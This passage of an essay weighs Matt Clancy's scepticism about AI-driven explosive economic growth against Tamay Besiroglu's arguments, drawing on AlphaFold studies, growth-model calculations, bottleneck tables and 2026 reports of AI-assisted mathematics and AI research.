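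*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's findings. Sun, Choi and Yin counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously solved one from the same cluster of similar proteins, leaving out the most recent year. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, yet Mohnen and Gans found fewer first-in-cluster structures for such proteins.

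Neither result is conclusive, because each depends on an uncertain assumption about what would have happened without AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues assume that the decline would have continued in a straight line. Mohnen and Gans assume that well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins would have followed similar paths, after adjusting for several known differences between them.

Sun and colleagues offer a useful way to quantify Clancy's comparison of streetlights and floodlights. They divide the chance of success with a tool by the chance without it, and ask how that ratio changes as a project moves further from existing knowledge. Researchers have more reason to stay close to known proteins if the ratio falls with distance, as it seems to for Phaser's method, and more reason to explore if it rises. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold's ratio rises, because it can predict the structures of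 many proteins that have no relative with a known structure.

Individual users of AlphaFold appear more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on it submitted 45–49% more protein structures than other structural biologists. The difference in published papers was much smaller, at 2.5% for individuals and 5.1% for laboratories. AlphaFold may not account for all of these differences, since the study could not rule out that AlphaFold users were already more innovative or better funded. According to Hill and Stein, a 2026 study by Yu found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that the citation gap between more and less cited researchers widened.

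Most of these data do not yet show medical gains. Early in drug discovery, researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in such tests on the newly predicted proteins up to 2024, but their estimate is imprecise, and their data leave out the many tests that drug companies never publish. They suspect that biologists must first learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease, which would make that work the next bottleneck. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers that built on AlphaFold, but they found no such link for the researchers or laboratories that used it.

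ProMarket described a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-designed molecules that had reached clinical trials. In Phase 1, which mainly checks safety, 80–90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40% succeeded, the same as usual. At those rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-designed molecules would pass both phases, compared with about 20 ordinary ones. The whole improvement comes from Phase 1, and the sample is small. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so most that began with an AlphaFold prediction in 2021 would not reach patients until the 2030s.

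## How likely Clancy thinks explosive growth is, and the case against him

The long wait for new drugs is one of many delays that make Clancy doubt AI would bring explosive growth. In his 2022 essay on automating invention, he was "more confident (though not certain)" that growth would not begin accelerating continuously in his lifetime. He thought AI was still far from doing everything scientists do.

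Clancy estimated the chance of explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), his debate with Tamay Besiroglu, then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of the research group Epoch. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average annual rate, sustained for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%, with most of Clancy's probability on growth near the low end of the definition. Both estimates assume AI that can do most or all of what people do now, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu thought such AI was about 80% likely this century, so his overall chance of AI-driven explosive growth was about 52%. Clancy didn't estimate whether or when such AI would arrive, but his overall chance would be 8–16% using Besiroglu's 80%.

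Clancy expects AI to raise growth. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he said that even 5% a year would be remarkable. He could see some precedent for 10% but called 20% very ambitious. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. Ten years of growth at that rate makes income about 1.2 times as large, compared with about six times at 20% a year.

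| Annual growth | Income after ten years (now = 1) | Equivalent years of growth at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 48 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 92 |

Some well-known optimistic forecasts are compatible with Clancy's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in October 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up in one field. By February 2026 he was 90% confident that there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to cpwalker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. For the whole economy, the interviewer in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) credited him with raising the possibility of 10% annual growth, which is half the debate's threshold for explosive growth.

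### What past growth suggests

Besiroglu argues that growth has accelerated this much before, after the invention of farming and during the Industrial Revolution. Several East Asian economies also grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepts this as a reason to give explosive growth some chance. But US growth stayed near 2% a year while electricity, the chemical industry and computers transformed daily life.

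Besiroglu thinks this is because none of those technologies could replace people as a source of ideas. In semi-endogenous models, doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because the extra workers also have more ideas. For much of history, higher output supported a larger population, which had more ideas. Human reproduction limits the speed of this cycle, but companies could make digital workers much faster. Clancy agrees that this makes explosive growth possible. He thinks it would take either much faster automation than in the past or the automation of every essential task.

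In 2024 he also questioned the comparison between explosive growth and the Industrial Revolution. Average growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year before it to about 1.6% after, but the economist Angus Maddison's estimates for 1200 to 1600 show growth at the later rates about a third of the time. Some of these periods of growth lasted 30 years before the gains were lost. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution sustained a rate that economies had often reached before, whereas modern economies have almost no experience of 20% annual growth. The argument is only suggestive because errors in medieval data can look like booms and slumps.

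His comparison with poorer countries is more persuasive. Suppose 100 billion digital scientists handed over blueprints for the next 50 years of technology. Clancy points out that many countries are already in this position, because the technology they use is about 50 years behind the United States. They can import advanced chips without learning to make them, and borrow abroad to pay. Yet even the most successful grew by about 10% a year, and perhaps 15% in their best year. The rare cases of 20% growth were small countries that had discovered natural resources. Early growth models predicted much faster catch-up, and Clancy thinks they were wrong because they left out the many small obstacles to using new technology.

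This is good evidence that blueprints alone would not produce 20% growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also supply the workers, since the countries catching up had to raise and train theirs.

### Can digital workers make up for the tasks left to people?

Besiroglu thinks growth could become explosive well before machines do everything. He estimates that if AI did 75% of all tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. People would also move to the remaining quarter of tasks, and he thinks the combined effect could multiply output by 10 to 100.

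The table below uses the task model to show what this requires. It assumes an unlimited supply of digital workers in an economy that starts with people doing everything. The last column shows how long the resulting gain could keep growth at 20% instead of 2%. These calculations are not from the debate, and they leave out any further gain from faster research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output when people keep 25% of tasks | How long the gain could sustain 20% growth |
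|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 7 times | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 17 years |
| 0.7 | 102 times | 28 years |

Besiroglu's range therefore corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.7. He argues that partial automation over decades would probably be enough, and that Clancy's argument requires it to take about a century. But in the table, at an elasticity of 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones uses for research, businesses would have to automate three-quarters of tasks within about 17 years. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the gain runs out before the ten years that the definition requires.

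Clancy thinks the history of automation points to a low elasticity. Employers could have multiplied the machines that unload ships or do calculations, but growth stayed steady. His clearest example is computers. He told 80,000 Hours that Moore's law had already let them do vastly more of the tasks they are good at, and that growth did not noticeably increase.

In the debate, he made the same point about the computing power used to train AI, which Besiroglu said had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. (Besiroglu also said it doubled every six months, which would be about a millionfold increase.) This is weaker evidence, because a model can affect growth only after businesses start using it, and in 2023 they had barely begun.

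Besiroglu replies that older machines each took over a small part of production and forced businesses to reorganise around them. A general AI could take over many tasks at once with less reorganisation, and developers can improve it by adding computing power. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough for 90% within a few decades. If that took 30 years and businesses automated tasks as soon as they could, machines would take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with about 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American businesses since 1950.

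He also expects the profit motive to speed up automation. As machines make some products cheap, whatever still needs human labour becomes relatively expensive, so investors have more to gain from automating it. Clancy agrees but says this has long been true. Wages and research spending are far higher than a century ago, yet growth is no faster. In 2024 he added that he had learned from his work on innovation policy how long important problems can persist despite strong incentives to solve them.

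Besiroglu argues that if the last human tasks hold back growth, automating them would cause a large burst of it. Low substitutability would then delay explosive growth but might make it more dramatic. The same happens on Clancy's staircase, so his forecast depends heavily on how long it takes to automate the last tasks.

### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down. The table gives his main examples from the debate and Besiroglu's replies.

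| Bottleneck | Clancy's examples | Besiroglu's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Most jobs involve some, and good enough robots are not guaranteed | High prices would attract investment in automating it |
| Materials | Rare earth metals | A material matters only if it is vital, hard to replace and hard to produce in much larger amounts |
| Data | A robot might have to learn a job as slowly as an apprentice | No specific reply |
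| Time | Crops, diseases and rocket tests | Parallel experiments, better designs and simulation |
| Regulation | Drug approval, building permits and professional licences | Enormous potential profits would create pressure to change or avoid the rules, though the outcome is uncertain |
| Demand for people | Concerts, teaching and political decisions | No specific reply |
| Rivalry | Advertising, patent disputes and politics | No specific reply |

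Clancy and Besiroglu differ most concretely about time. Engineers now launch one rocket, watch it explode and redesign it, but Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds at once. This could be expensive when each choice depends on earlier results. If a design needs five such choices with ten options each, a team can make them one at a time with 50 tests over five rounds. To get the answer in a single round, it might have to test all 100,000 combinations. A much richer economy could sometimes afford that, but researchers still couldn't learn in a month how patients fare after five years, unless they found an earlier sign that predicted the result. Besiroglu hopes AI predictions and simulations will make some trials unnecessary, but AlphaFold has not yet reduced the number of protein structures determined in the lab.

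On regulation, Besiroglu notes that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to restrict it. But many of Clancy's examples are rules about selling medicines or practising law, which governments can enforce without knowing who trained which model. Besiroglu also fears that AI could weaken democracy by making human labour less valuable, leaving those who profit from AI to shape the rules. Clancy replies that AI would already have to be very powerful for this to happen, and the other bottlenecks might prevent that.

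Clancy doesn't think any one of these obstacles would be enough to prevent explosive growth. Different ones would hold back different industries, while industries without them might grow quickly and then matter less to overall growth. If industries that make up 20% of spending grow by 50% a year and the rest grow by 2%, the economy grows by 11.6%. If the fast industries' prices then fall so far that they make up only 5% of spending, growth drops to 4.4%, even though those industries are improving as quickly as before.

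Clancy also thinks Besiroglu's case depends on too many unknowns: whether AI can learn from parallel experiments, design much better ones or replace them with simulations, and whether profit and political change would remove the regulatory barriers. If all five had to happen and each independently had a 70% chance, the overall chance would be 17%, within Clancy's range. But the first three are partly alternative ways of saving time, and the chance that at least one of them works would be 97% with the same odds. Clancy's argument is stronger when the bottlenecks are different in kind, as drug approval and physical work are, because solving one doesn't help with the others.

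Clancy accepts that machines may eventually do everything, perhaps better than people. But he told 80,000 Hours that growth might not become explosive even then. If full automation takes a long time, people will be rich when it arrives and may spend much of their money on things they want from other people. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, pay a great deal to see her in person even though they can stream her music at any time. Such spending could keep GDP growth moderate even if technology accelerated as it does on his staircase.

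### How far to trust growth models

Clancy is reluctant to rely on any growth model this far outside historical experience, because simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may determine the result. He concludes from the models that advanced AI should raise growth, but he doesn't use them to judge by how much. Besiroglu thinks this uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that growth won't explode, and he considers any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable.

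A later model from Epoch has a default result of roughly 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, but *on not feeling the agi* points out that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. Clancy expects these to be among the most important bottlenecks.

Besiroglu's case did not depend on AI arriving soon. In 2023 he expected most automation to happen around the middle of the century. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and the researcher Ege Erdil still put it at 2045 or later, and they also discussed the potential for explosive growth. At the end of the debate, Clancy proposed meeting again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

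### Why a modest speed-up would matter

The newest post in Clancy's newsletter on 1 June 2026, *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, estimates what one year of slightly faster growth would be worth but gives no new odds on explosive growth. It treats growth of 2.1% instead of 2% as a 5% increase in that year's rate of progress.

US income is around $90,000 per person, so the extra 0.1% is $90 a year. That comes to $765 billion for 340 million people over 25 more working years. Clancy also assumes that life expectancy rises by 5% more than usual that year, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person. If a year of life is valued at $282,000, the health gain is $479 billion and the total gain is about $1.2 trillion. The government's highest value for a year of life is $1.5 million, which would raise the health gain alone to about $2.6 trillion.

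The simple version ignores population change and does not discount future benefits, but Clancy's fuller model also gives $1.2 trillion. By the simple method, a single year at 5% growth would be worth about $23 trillion in income, or three-quarters of a year's US output, so AI could be very valuable without coming near explosive growth. The estimate assumes that the gains are widely shared, but they might not be if most of the income went to the owners of AI.

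### Testing his premises against 2026

In 2024 Clancy named two signs that would make him take explosive growth more seriously. The better sign was rapid adoption of AI across many industries, since his forecast rests on obstacles to adoption. The other was smaller research teams, which would suggest that scientists were using AI to do the work of co-authors. He also said that progress in language models had made him glad he no longer wrote literature reviews full-time.

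Clancy's 2022 view that AI was far from doing all that scientists do looks much weaker after this year's results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. One person would need roughly 440 years to work that many hours, which shows how quickly digital workers can multiply. How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. According to Andreas Maier, OpenAI released another AI-generated proof in November that settled how fast anyone can multiply very large matrices.

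These proofs test whether AI can do the thinking in research, but they barely test Clancy's bottlenecks, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or licence.

AI research is a better test of whether people still slow a process that is mostly automated. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found that AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. If every change were an equal and essential task, automating the other 12% would allow people to put about 14% more labour into each remaining change. The true gain could be larger, since a person may now spend much less time on each change.

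A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process could run on its own. Both accounts are consistent with AI partly automating the work, with growing benefits, though neither measures how much of the lab's progress came from AI.

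Anthropic also reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but according to *When AI builds itself*, AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Overall progress may have sped up by less than code output. If coding used to take half of a project's time and now takes an eighth as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

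In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts challenge Clancy's expectation that machines will take over tasks slowly, and they make his 2022 forecast for his own lifetime seem less likely to hold. They don't directly change his 10–20% estimate, because he already assumes very capable AI in making it.

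None of these results measures growth across the economy. An IMF article (2025) described AI's contribution to productivity as modest so far, though it predates this year's breakthroughs. It suggested that the benefits would come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies but depend on new ways of organising work. In June 2026, Charles Jones, whose models Clancy draws on, was more open to a dramatic outcome. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that "we're kind of on that path" to the abundance that AI executives predict, but pointed out that most jobs outside software engineering include parts that are difficult or impossible to automate.
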